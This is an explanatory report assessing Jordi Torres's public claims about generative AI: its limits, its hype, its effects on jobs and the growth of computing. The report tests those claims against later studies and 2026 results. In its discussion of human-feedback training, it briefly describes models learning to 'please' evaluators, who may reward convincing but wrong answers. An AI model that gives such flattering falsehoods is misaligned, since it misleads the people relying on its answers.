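# Jordi Torres's public views on generative AI: its limits, its hype and its risks

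## Who is Jordi Torres, and why does he want the public to understand AI?

Jordi Torres (Barcelona, 1964) is professor of computer architecture at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) and a senior researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national centre for very large computers. Since 2023 he has also explained artificial intelligence (AI) to the Spanish and Catalan public in a short book, in the press and on television. He mostly discusses generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. It became a common topic of conversation at the end of 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public.

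### From parallel machines to deep learning

Torres came to AI from the hardware side. In the *Epilogue* to his textbook *Supercomputing for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he traces his career to learning as a student about parallelism, the splitting of one computation into parts that many processors handle at once. He did his doctoral work at the European Center for Parallelism of Barcelona, which Mateo Valero led and which later grew into the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). In 1992 he spent some months at the University of Illinois with the team behind Cedar, an experimental supercomputer for studying how to extract parallel work from programs written as a single sequence of steps. According to the BSC's biography of him, *Jordi Torres*, he joined the centre in 2005 as a founding team member and led a research group there in its early years.

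Around 2006, Torres's research began to include machine learning, in which programs pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In 2014 a colleague, Jordi Nin, introduced him to deep learning, the branch that uses neural networks with many layers. Torres was struck that graphics processors (GPUs), which supercomputing centres had long used for numerical simulation, were now powering AI. He studied deep learning at summer courses in 2015 and 2016, in his early fifties, and remembers being one of the older people in the room.

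Torres's expertise is in how engineers train AI systems and the machines they need to do it, but he discusses consciousness, jobs and weapons as a well-read scientist and citizen, often relying on other people's work.

Explaining things to outsiders is also part of his job. *Jordi Torres Viñals*, a profile updated in July 2023 by Barcelona's Centre de Cultura Contemporània (CCCB), describes him as an adviser to the management of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) whose role includes publicising the BSC's research. He was scientific adviser to the CCCB's 2023–24 exhibition on artificial intelligence, which the two institutions produced jointly. The BSC also produced his popular book and launched it at the CCCB in front of 400 people. At the launch, Valero, by then the BSC's director, called for more European supercomputers. When Torres writes that computing power has determined how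 fast AI advances, he may well be right, but he is also making the case for his employer's machines.

### Language models, parameters and supercomputers

Most of what Torres says about chatbots depends on a few technical ideas. A neural network is made up of a very large number of artificial neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 5, with weights of 0.5 and −0.1. It computes 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a fixed rule turns that into a signal for the next neurons. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Torres gave much the same account in *Tenemos que pensar en cómo controlar la IA porque es muy potente* (Rada, 2024), an interview for the Spanish science news agency SINC, but he simplified the output to either 0 or 1. Neurons in current networks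 generally pass on graded values.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Torres (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial explicada a los humanos*, his popular book, describes the training as a guessing exercise:

1. The program hides a word in a text and the network predicts it.
2. The program compares the prediction with the word that was really there.
3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and moves on to another word.

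Nobody has to prepare an answer key, because the hidden word is the answer. After training on billions of texts, the network can also write, by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Torres told Rada that "Obama" follows "Barack" millions of times in a model's training texts, but the name Jordi Torres seldom appears, which is why the free version of ChatGPT gave no information about him.

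Predicting text was not enough to make a usable product. GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT grew out of, had picked up a lot of the internet's misinformation and prejudice, so OpenAI added a round of training in which people gave feedback on the answers.

The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023.

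Adjusting that many numbers requires a supercomputer, which links thousands of processors to work on one problem. Torres's example in the book is a Google translation network with 600 billion parameters. One specialised chip would have needed 22 years to train it, but 2,048 chips working together did it in four days. Twenty-two years is about 8,000 days, so splitting the work among 2,048 chips brings it to just under four days if nothing is lost in dividing it up. Much of the work in Torres's field is keeping that loss small. Barcelona's own machine, MareNostrum 5, has 4,480 GPUs. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center says each one is twice as powerful as the whole of MareNostrum 1, which in 2005 filled a chapel of some 160 square metres and ranked fourth in the world.

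### A short book and a small record

The popular book, whose title means "Artificial Intelligence Explained to Humans", came out in September 2023 with a Catalan edition, *La intel·ligència artificial explicada als humans* (2023). It runs to 136 pages, and its publisher, Plataforma Editorial (2023), presented it as a sort of biography of AI. Torres wrote it for readers with no technical or scientific background, and says in the preface that he generalises on purpose, in plain language and in chronological order. Each chapter answers a question:

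1. Is AI displacing human beings?
2. How did people create the first AI?
3. How did an AI begin to learn from humans?
4. How did an AI manage to learn by itself?
5. How has an AI managed to be creative?
6. Could an AI come to think?
7. Should the impact of today's AI worry us?
8. Can we do without AI?

Chapters 2 to 5 present the history of AI as four successive approaches. First came AI built on knowledge that people wrote down, then AI that learned from data, then AI that learned from its own experience, as in game-playing programs. Torres calls the fourth "brute-force" AI, because it progresses by using more data, larger networks and more computing power. The last three chapters cover common sense, opaque systems, ethics, the effect on society, regulation and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

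Torres told Rada that he and the publisher closed the book's text at the end of May 2023, so it covers ChatGPT and the arrival of GPT-4 but nothing later. In March 2024, he said that no research result since then had surprised him, though the speed of adoption had. In the same interview, he distanced himself a little from the book's claim that AI will transform humanity more than the Industrial Revolution did. He said that the editor had sharpened what he thinks and that, as a scientist, he was not in the habit of writing headlines, but he was still willing to defend the claim.

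There is little material besides the book. El Periódico (2023) interviewed him that September. The SINC interview appeared on 18 March 2024, and his signed column, *La IA, una herramienta extremadamente potente sin conciencia ni sentido común* (2024), appeared a day later. The title means "AI, an extremely powerful tool without consciousness or common sense". The textbook followed in August 2025, with a second edition in January 2026. It grew out of his university courses and is about training models on supercomputers, so it is less useful on social questions. He discloses in it that he used ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI tools to help with the writing, illustration and language editing.

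The *Presentación* in Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, includes short passages based on the book and on conversations with Torres. The wording may be the magazine's rather than Torres's. The editorial on the same page, which warns of companies losing control of AI, is by the magazine's director, Juan Manuel Zafra.

The preface and chapter 5 are freely available in both languages as a publisher's excerpt. Chapters 6 to 8 are not, so this report relies mostly on the interviews and the column for the subjects those chapters cover. No interviews from 2025 or 2026 turned up, nor did any recent posts from his personal blog. He may have said a good deal since March 2024, so his remarks from that month may not reflect his current views.

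### The case for public understanding

In the preface, Torres explains why he is writing. He begins with the many people who browse the internet or open apps every day without realising that they are using AI and that it shapes what they do. He writes that this ignorance leaves them entirely at AI's mercy.

He then describes public opinion in 2023 as polarised between people who saw AI as an ally against society's great problems and people who saw it as an enemy of humanity, perhaps because they had learned from science fiction to expect machines that rebel. Most people, in his account, were uneasy and confused, because ignorance leads to confusion, fear and rejection.

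Those who explain AI are partly to blame. Experts tend to be too technical. Popularisers have to convey the essence of the subject in clear language, which Torres considers difficult and perhaps impossible, and too often the audience gives up. Torres, himself an expert, attempts this in his book.

The last step in Torres's argument is political. He argues that everyone has a right to understand the AI revolution and form an opinion of it, because people need that to weigh the risks against the benefits and to steer the technology somewhere good. This is somewhat urgent, since AI will keep developing whether or not people catch up. He told El Periódico again that autumn that people must understand AI to decide where it should take them, and that this needed more collective awareness than there was.

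Torres gave Rada an example. Most people would approve of AI that interprets medical images, but the same technology detects faces, and China uses it to control its population. Catalonia had debated putting such cameras in prisons, and Torres asked whether that was good or bad. An engineer can explain that the hospital and the prison would use the same method, but everybody should decide whether the prison gets the cameras, and Torres wants people to have an opinion before they decide. His call for regulation follows from this.

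Torres held this conviction before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 he published an open-access guide to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). FIB's *Jordi Torres's new book on Artificial Intelligence topics* (2021), a notice from the UPC's computing school, quoted him as saying that progress in the field was unstoppable and that the way to get better use out of it was to put it in as many hands as possible. The guide was for people who could program, but by 2023 he was addressing people who couldn't.

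### Does knowing more change anything?

Torres assumes that understanding gives people some control, which is only partly true of an individual. Someone who learns that an algorithm ranks the videos on their phone can distrust it or close the app, but the ranking doesn't change, and doing more depends on what the company and the law allow. "At its mercy" describes a lack of power at least as much as a lack of knowledge. The argument works better for citizens acting together, which is the conclusion Torres reaches.

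His claim that ignorance breeds rejection is less well supported. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used cross-country data and six further studies and found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. Four surveys showed that most people expect the opposite. Their data fit the explanation that AI seems magical to people who know little about it, and inspires awe when it does things that seem to need a human. Fear is a separate matter, since a person can be afraid of AI and still want to use it. But if rejection means avoiding AI, Torres is wrong that knowing less about it makes people more likely to reject it.

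This strengthens his first worry, because the people least equipped to judge the technology are the most eager to adopt it. Longoni and the other two researchers also conclude that companies may do well to aim their marketing at consumers who know less about AI. They add that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing, which gives businesses a reason to leave the explaining to others.

The most important question for a book like his is whether an explanation improves judgement. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. In the study, 274 adults in the United States either watched a video on the history of AI or worked through a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing between responses according to a reward. The tutorial is close to what Torres's fifth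 chapter teaches. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to win a charity donation, extract money for no stated cause, or steer them to a particular hotel.

The odds of giving in were 42% lower among those who had done the tutorial, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 1% to 66%). The persuasion came straight after the lesson, so the study did not measure how long the effect lasts. The tutorial also contained examples of manipulation, which may partly explain the result. The tutorial group did not become suspicious of everything. Among those who paid, they gave more to the charity than the video group (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust does not explain the difference.

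This agrees with *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review which concludes that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than simply raising it. In one experiment it covers, people who had been taught about machine learning relied on a model when it performed well and were more cautious when its output was doubtful. The review also cites a panel study in the United States, Spain and Chile, in which AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only through people's attitudes. For a Spanish populariser, this is a mild warning that facts alone may not change readers' views much.

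*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment on people looking for health information. Explaining the risks of language models moderately lowered participants' general trust in them (by 0.45 standard deviations). Only those who scored higher on an objective test of AI literacy also became more confident about their decisions. Those who scored lower lost more trust and gained no confidence, and people less inclined to think analytically became less confident. Torres writes for beginners, the group that benefited least from the explanation. But a book is much longer than a warning, and has room to supply the background those participants lacked.

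Some readers also finish a popular book feeling like experts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people who rated their own AI literacy highly relied on the AI more, even though they trusted its competence less. The study suggests one possible explanation, which it did not test: such people misjudge how well they do with AI's help. Self-ratings may partly measure confidence, which would help explain why this result is the opposite of those based on objective tests. The same caution applies to Fan and colleagues' literacy scores, but not to their main result, which is based on what people did.

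All these studies look at individuals deciding whether to believe, pay or rely on a machine. None of them tests Torres's larger hope that a public which understands AI will choose better rules for it. Knowing how a model predicts the next word might well protect someone from a manipulative chatbot, but it is far less clear how much it would help a voter decide about cameras in a Catalan prison.

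## What does he say language models cannot do?

Between September 2023 and March 2024, Torres said that language models do not understand what they write, cannot tell cause from effect, lack common sense and cannot reason. He based much of this on how engineers build the models.

### A compressed copy with pieces missing

In the popular book, Torres explains training as guessing hidden words and correcting the errors. This description fits two kinds of model, which he distinguishes only in chapter 13 of his textbook, *Introduction to Large Language Models*. In models such as BERT, the hidden word can be anywhere in the sentence. The GPT models behind ChatGPT receive only the words before the gap, so they always predict the next word.

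Torres writes that one simple way to think of a trained network's billions of parameters is as a compressed version of everything it has read. All of Wikipedia made up only about 3% of GPT-3's training material. He compares the process to compressing a computer file, where encoding makes the file more compact and decoding reverses this. ChatGPT is decoding when it writes an answer. Because the parameters do not store the original sentences word for word, the answer is grammatical but approximate, with some of the detail lost.

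Torres traces hallucinations to that loss. In March 2024 he told Rada that a program decompressing an image has to work out the missing pixels, and usually does this well but sometimes distorts the picture. He thought ChatGPT had learned to talk convincingly but lacked precise information. The book gives outdated training data as a second cause.

The analogy explains why a fact goes missing, but it doesn't really explain why the model puts a falsehood in its place with no sign of doubt. A badly compressed photograph often looks blurred, whereas an invented date looks just like a real one. The model produces falsehoods partly because it has to produce some next word, and many wrong words fit the grammar. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with Torres's point a page later that GPT-3 learned to write passable code although nobody had set out to teach it, since compressed files don't gain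 new skills.

OpenAI added human feedback for a different reason, to curb what GPT-3 had picked up from the internet. In chapter 13, Torres explains that engineers first adjust the model on good examples of questions and answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as human judges would, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Torres describes this as teaching the model to "please" its evaluators. It can reduce offensive answers, but it cannot restore lost detail, and an evaluator who doesn't check a date may well reward a wrong one that looks convincing. Torres concedes that GPT-4 was still prone to the same kinds of falsehood.

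In 2024 he suggested training the model further on a specialist database, such as one on health. The textbook describes a more direct remedy, retrieval, in which the program looks up documents and the model bases its answer on them. The model then relies less on the information stored in its parameters.

### Barack Obama and Jordi Torres

Torres's contrast between Barack Obama's name and his own is easier to see with numbers. The probabilities here are made up.

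| Text so far | Likeliest next words (made-up probabilities) |
|---|---|
| Barack | Obama 0.97; Hussein 0.01 |
| Jordi Torres is a | professor 0.06; footballer 0.05; lawyer 0.04 |
| Jordi Torres is a professor | of 0.90; at 0.05 |
| Jordi Torres is a professor of | history 0.08; economics 0.07; computer 0.05 |

A program that always picks the most likely word writes "Barack Obama", which is right. It also writes "Jordi Torres is a professor of history", which reads just as well but is wrong, because his subject is computer architecture. If the program instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, the chance that it continues with "professor of computer" is 0.06 × 0.90 × 0.05, or about 1 in 370. The grammar makes "of" very likely after "professor", but the words that state the facts, "professor" and "computer", each have a low probability.

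The free version of ChatGPT told Rada that it had no specific information about an expert named Jordi Torres up to January 2022, rather than inventing a career for him. It added that he might have become known later or might not be prominent worldwide.

Torres offered two explanations. The first was that the program avoids hallucinating by discarding a next word with a very low probability. That can't be enough, because the program would still have other words to choose from and would carry on writing. The second, which is better, was that human supervisors had taken part in the training and ChatGPT had learned to give what he called an escape answer. A model without that training could easily have produced the history professor.

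### A parrot that talks very well

In September 2023 El Periódico's interviewer brought up "stochastic parrots", a critics' name for programs that string words together by probability. Torres agreed, saying the algorithms were like a parrot that speaks very well but does not understand what it is saying or what causality is, and he called this essential. In the book he writes that ChatGPT cannot yet read a book, if reading means grasping the content, and he compares it to the word suggestions in WhatsApp. In November 2023 Telos printed passages based on his views alongside an editorial by Zafra (2023). According to these passages, even the most advanced AI could not think and was not conscious, though it could develop an enormous capacity for language and creation.

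His description of the training is accurate, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The training task is to predict a word, which doesn't specify what a network must develop internally to predict well. For example, a network that has never seen the sum "347 + 586 =" can reliably complete it correctly only if its parameters carry out something like addition. Arevalo (2026), explaining language models in a Spanish mathematics publication, accepts that they only guess the next word but adds that a simple rule, repeated on a large scale, can produce extraordinarily complex behaviour.

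Torres is also less consistent about "understanding" than the parrot comparison implies. In the same chapter of the popular book, he writes that GPT models can interpret what words mean from their context, and in his summary at the end he describes ChatGPT as designed to understand and generate dialogue. He seems to use "understand" both for handling a sentence correctly and for knowing what its words are about, as a person does. The parrot comparison is mainly about the second sense, which is much harder to test.

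### The rooster and the sunrise

In his column of 19 March 2024, Torres writes that AI does not understand even something as basic as cause and effect. In an example he takes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, an AI can detect that the rooster's crow and the sunrise go together but cannot tell which causes the other.

The rooster appears in Pearl (2022), in *Discurso de aceptación*, a speech accepting a prize from the BBVA Foundation. Pearl divides knowledge into three layers:

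1. Prediction. We hear the rooster and expect the dawn.
2. Intervention. Would the sun come up sooner if we made the rooster crow?
3. Counterfactuals. Was it the aspirin that cured my headache, or the good news my wife brought?

Some invented figures show the difference between the first two. Suppose the sun rises within an hour after 90 of every 100 crows. The probability of dawn within an hour after a crow is then 0.90. If somebody instead makes the rooster crow at a random hour, the probability is about 0.04, because dawn falls in only one hour of the 24. In Pearl's notation, these probabilities are P(dawn | crow) and P(dawn | do(crow)). Without further assumptions, a record of crows and dawns gives only the first.

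Pearl says that statistics and machine learning excel at prediction, but that researchers now also have the theory and the algorithms for a robot to compute counterfactuals. He uses the rooster example to show the limit of learning from correlations alone, which Torres extends to AI in general. Pearl was speaking five months before ChatGPT came out.

A language model also learns from more than a record of when roosters crow and when the sun rises. The text it learns from includes people's accounts of what causes what, including the results of their own experiments. The model can therefore answer the rooster question correctly by repeating what it has read, so its answer is poor evidence either way. A fair test would use unfamiliar causes and effects, so that the model could not rely on remembered text.

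Newer systems can also intervene. Chapter 13 of the textbook describes agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, writes code, runs it and corrects its own mistakes. Changing a line of code and rerunning the program to see what happens is a small experiment of the kind in Pearl's second layer. An agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from the result, as people do. Torres's statement is true of a program that only looks for correlations in data, but it was too sweeping as a claim about language models.

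### A ninth row on the chessboard

Torres told Rada that AI is, deep down, stupid. As evidence, he said that a program that wins at chess on the usual 8 by 8 board cannot play on an 8 by 9 board, where any average player would beat it.

An article in Telos gives evidence of this kind of brittleness. It describes an AI system that had learned Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball and a paddle. When researchers raised the paddle or added a block of indestructible bricks, human players adapted almost at once, but the system failed. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, attributed the difference to people building causal models of what they see.

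Chess programs cope well with a different kind of novelty, positions that nobody has played before. In an interview about the future of AI (Russell and Woodson, 2020), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explains that a game soon reaches such a position and that the program handles it by looking ahead at where each move leads. He recommends the same approach for self-driving cars, because training on examples alone leaves them helpless in unexpected situations. A chess program can look ahead because it has the rules, but adding a ninth row to the board changes those rules.

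Torres is right that a program built for one board doesn't adjust to another by itself, but programmers can often adapt it with modest effort. Fairy-Stockfish, a free program based on the chess program Stockfish, plays chess variants on boards of several sizes. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, for shogi on a 9 by 9 board and for go on a 19 by 19 board, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

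The bigger problem is that his example isn't a language model. Anyone can tell ChatGPT in one sentence that the board has an extra row, and it can at least take the change into account, though it may not play well. Torres stresses in the book that GPT models are adaptable and acquire skills beyond those they were trained for, which is the opposite of what the chessboard is meant to show.

### Several Einsteins

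In the same interview, Torres said, paraphrasing Russell, that it would take several Einsteins with disruptive inventions before AI could be aware of itself, reason, have common sense or distinguish cause from effect. The column repeats the point and adds "if it is ever achieved".

Russell's recorded views are close to this but narrower. In a 2019 getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he said that human-level AI is several breakthroughs away, but warned that breakthroughs can come overnight. That warning fits poorly with "if it is ever achieved". Speaking to Woodson a few months later, he listed some of the open problems: combining knowledge with learning, making decisions over long periods, and building new concepts on top of old ones. These are all abilities, and he did not list self-awareness, which Torres puts first.

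The reference to Einsteins is older. Guillén Torres writes in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1978 that success would require 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project's funding. Russell may have passed on a version of this joke, or Jordi Torres may have added it to Russell's point about breakthroughs.

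Some of what Russell found missing in 2020 arrived soon afterwards. He said then that nobody could really have a conversation with a digital assistant, and he expected researchers to work out language in the 2020s. ChatGPT came out in 2022. He also said that a child learns what a giraffe is from one picture, while a machine needs thousands or millions. A language model can now learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, although only after training on far more text than any child reads. In February 2026 Russell still thought artificial general intelligence was several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview.

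### Common sense and reasoning in the textbook

Torres wrote in March 2024 that AI had no common sense, but his view later shifted. In chapter 13 of the 2025–26 textbook, he writes that a model that gets very good at predicting what comes next begins to pick up knowledge about grammar, common sense, world facts "and even reasoning".

Another of the chapter's examples suggests how prediction might lead there. In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" means the animal. The network handles such links through attention, a calculation that scores how relevant each word is to every other word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "it" scores 3 with "animal" and 1 with "street", and we ignore the other words, the conversion raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by the total.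 "Animal" gets a weight of 0.88 and "street" gets 0.12, and the network mixes in information from the two words in those proportions.

Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" mean the street. To get both sentences right, and others like them, a model needs parameters that function as knowledge that animals get tired and streets don't. Many people would call that common sense, though it can be patchy. Lecture slides from UC Davis show an early ChatGPT stating that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then, when asked which of the two is not bigger, replying that neither was bigger than the other.

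Torres's sentence can be read cautiously, since knowledge about reasoning is not quite the same as being able to reason. Elsewhere in the chapter, he writes more directly that the wording of a request can unlock "latent reasoning abilities", and gives the example of asking a model to work step by step. With that technique and a few sample solutions, Google's PaLM model solved 58% of a set of school-level mathematics problems.

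There are reasons to be cautious about this change. Torres wrote the chapter for engineers, to explain why these models need supercomputers, and he had help from AI tools with the text. He still calls a language model a "statistical engine", and he doesn't mention or withdraw his earlier statements. But he published the chapter under his own name, and its account of reasoning is incompatible with what he told Rada. The chapter doesn't discuss consciousness or the rooster, so his 2024 statements are the latest on record on those subjects.

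### New mathematics in 2026

Since then, AI has gone well beyond school problems. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions that take in several numbers and return several numbers, using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a function passes a certain test on its derivatives, another function of the same kind can undo it. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force, meaning by trying candidates one after another. Torres uses "brute-force AI" in a different sense, for AI that relies on scale, and AI of that kind helped to find the counterexample.

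A long proof is harder to produce by luck than a counterexample, because every step has to be correct. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

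This seems to count as reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. Torres was talking about the technology of 2024, but the methods he describes in the textbook mostly extend what already existed: larger networks, step-by-step working, reinforcement learning and outside tools, all built on a network design from 2017. They look more like a lot of engineering than the work of several Einsteins, though one could argue that the disruptive inventions he asked for have since arrived.

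Whether the models understand mathematics depends on which of the two senses of "understand" is meant. If understanding an idea means using it correctly where nobody has used it before, a new proof is very strong evidence of understanding, and the parrot comparison fails, at least for mathematics. If understanding also requires some acquaintance with the things that words stand for, mathematics is a poor test, because a proof depends on definitions and rules and can be written without that acquaintance.

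The proofs are even less informative about consciousness. Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, and the result doesn't depend on whether the proof's author experienced anything. Torres told Rada that a conscious machine was impossible with the technology of the time, and nothing in these results contradicts him. He was wrong to put reasoning and self-awareness on the same list, as if both had to come from the same inventions.

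## Does he think AI is overhyped?

Torres thinks AI is partly overhyped. In September 2023 El Periódico asked him how AI would develop over the next ten years, and he said it would change everything, though he didn't know how. He added that people in every sector had spent the past year guessing how AI would affect them, and that some of the guesses were greatly exaggerated. The two statements are compatible, since a technology can matter enormously even if some forecasts about it are exaggerated. But he didn't say which guesses he meant, and his own forecast is so vague that hardly any outcome could refute it.

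The exaggeration Torres identifies comes from science fiction. In his March 2024 column, he describes AI as the natural evolution of computing, developed gradually in laboratories over decades, and far from the independent being shown in films.

Torres is less restrained in his popular book, where he calls the possibilities of generative AI almost infinite. He expects models trained on medical or business data to soon become the greatest experts in those fields.

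### What he defends about the Industrial Revolution

El Periódico also asked about his claim that AI would be humanity's greatest revolution, comparable to steam, electricity or the internet. Torres replied that the world would change a lot, but perhaps not only because of AI, and that people had survived the arrival of the internet. By March 2024 he was saying that the sharper wording about the Industrial Revolution came from his editor.

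He defended a narrower claim to Rada, that AI is a more powerful tool than any before it because it automates work that isn't manual, including creative work. Automation had until then affected people on production lines, he said, but now it would reach people who had gone to university thinking that nobody would take their jobs. His own computing students would feel the full effect, because machines could already program, and he was asking ChatGPT for help with some routines.

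The prediction about intellectual work is easier to check than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which would need decades of figures on output and living standards.

### Programmers and other workers

Rada asked Torres about an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Torres agreed with it, but was not especially gloomy. He said that his grandfather had worked 80 hours a week and his son worked 40, and asked whether that was good or bad. He worried about the speed of the change, because someone who loses a job today can't start in a different field tomorrow. He saw nothing wrong with a machine doing part of a job. Doctors could hand over the mechanical part of their work, and a film director could supervise ten films instead of one.

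The film example is less reassuring than he seems to have intended. If each director supervises ten films and the number of films doesn't rise tenfold, some directors lose their work. The IMF's 60% includes both jobs that AI threatens and jobs it makes more productive, and the IMF expected roughly half of them to benefit.

Torres was right about programming itself. By the time of the textbook, he was writing in *Preface* that the marginal cost of writing programs "has collapsed" and that tools now produce in minutes what used to take weeks. He thinks the scarce skill is now making software run correctly and economically on large machines, which the textbook teaches.

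The effect on employment is less clear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. The paper compared workers within the same firms, which makes a general slump in technology companies a less likely explanation, but rising interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may still account for some of the fall.

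*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Both results can be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay or hours of existing staff. That would make Torres's students more vulnerable than their teachers.

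Both studies cover the years before the much more capable coding agents of 2026. An estimate for that year covers one company, Anthropic. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half. Even the lower figure would mean that AI now does a good deal of skilled intellectual work, though it doesn't show that anybody lost a job.

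### The brute-force account

Torres attributes AI's progress to data, algorithms and machines. In the preface to the popular book, he writes that its pace depends on the machines. He told Rada that the good mathematical ideas already existed in the 1980s, but no computer could carry them out in a reasonable time. In 2012 a neural network did extremely well in an image-recognition contest, and researchers then found they could spread training over many chips at once.

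A common rule of thumb shows why this approach is so expensive. The number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word pieces in the training text. For GPT-3 that gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Torres writes that the computing needed for text-generating AI had lately been doubling every three or four months, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year, and that very few organisations could afford it. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the computing needed.

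In September 2023, Torres told El Periódico that generative AI had advanced by brute force and that he didn't think its exponential growth would continue, because there weren't enough chips or data. He had seen the chip shortage first-hand, since the BSC was still waiting for Nvidia processors that Elon Musk was ordering by the thousand. In March 2024, he still called further progress a challenge because developers had used all the data on the internet, the networks already had billions of parameters, and the machines consumed a lot.

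### Did the growth stop?

He was talking about data and computing power, so the fairest test of what he said is whether they kept growing exponentially. He was asked about a ten-year period, and only about three years have passed.

The best-known figures suggest that growth in computing continued. Globaia, a website that charts data from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows a fivefold increase each year. That is slower than the rate in Torres's book but still exponential, with a doubling about every five months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* summarises a study commissioned by Google DeepMind on whether computing, power or data would halt the trend before 2030. The study concluded that each obstacle could probably be overcome.

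New information from Anthropic complicates this. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A widely used outside estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. If that figure had grown fivefold each year, a leading model three years later would have used 125 times as much, or 2.5 × 10²⁷. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 4% of that.

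So Torres may have been partly right about the growth of individual training runs. The total does include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. But a commenter there notes that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Kaplan's figures also cover only one company, and they don't show that a shortage held Anthropic back, since it may have found more efficient ways to improve its models.

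AI models' abilities have grown faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before that release and has risen by about 14 points a year since.

| Date | Best score on the index |
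|---|---|
| September 2023, when Torres made the forecast | 126 |
| November 2026, if the earlier rate had continued | about 145 |
| November 2026, on the trend since September 2024 | about 168 |
| November 2026, actual record | 174 |

Anyone who took his remark to mean that AI would soon stop improving quickly was badly misled. It is harder to decide whether ability has grown "exponentially". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. The index rises in a straight line, but the same progress could appear as a curve on another scale.

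### Better methods and better data

If computing grew less than outsiders assumed while ability grew more, something else must have improved. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get a better result from the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* earlier estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, or by a factor of 6³ = 216 over three years. The estimate relied on outside figures for training compute, so if those were too high for the later models, methods improved even faster.

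For example, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The improvement came mostly from later training, above all reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

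The shortage of data also turned out to matter less than Torres expected, partly because developers improved the data they had. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions may well differ for the biggest models. Still, the experiment suggests that choosing and cleaning text can make up for a lack of new text.

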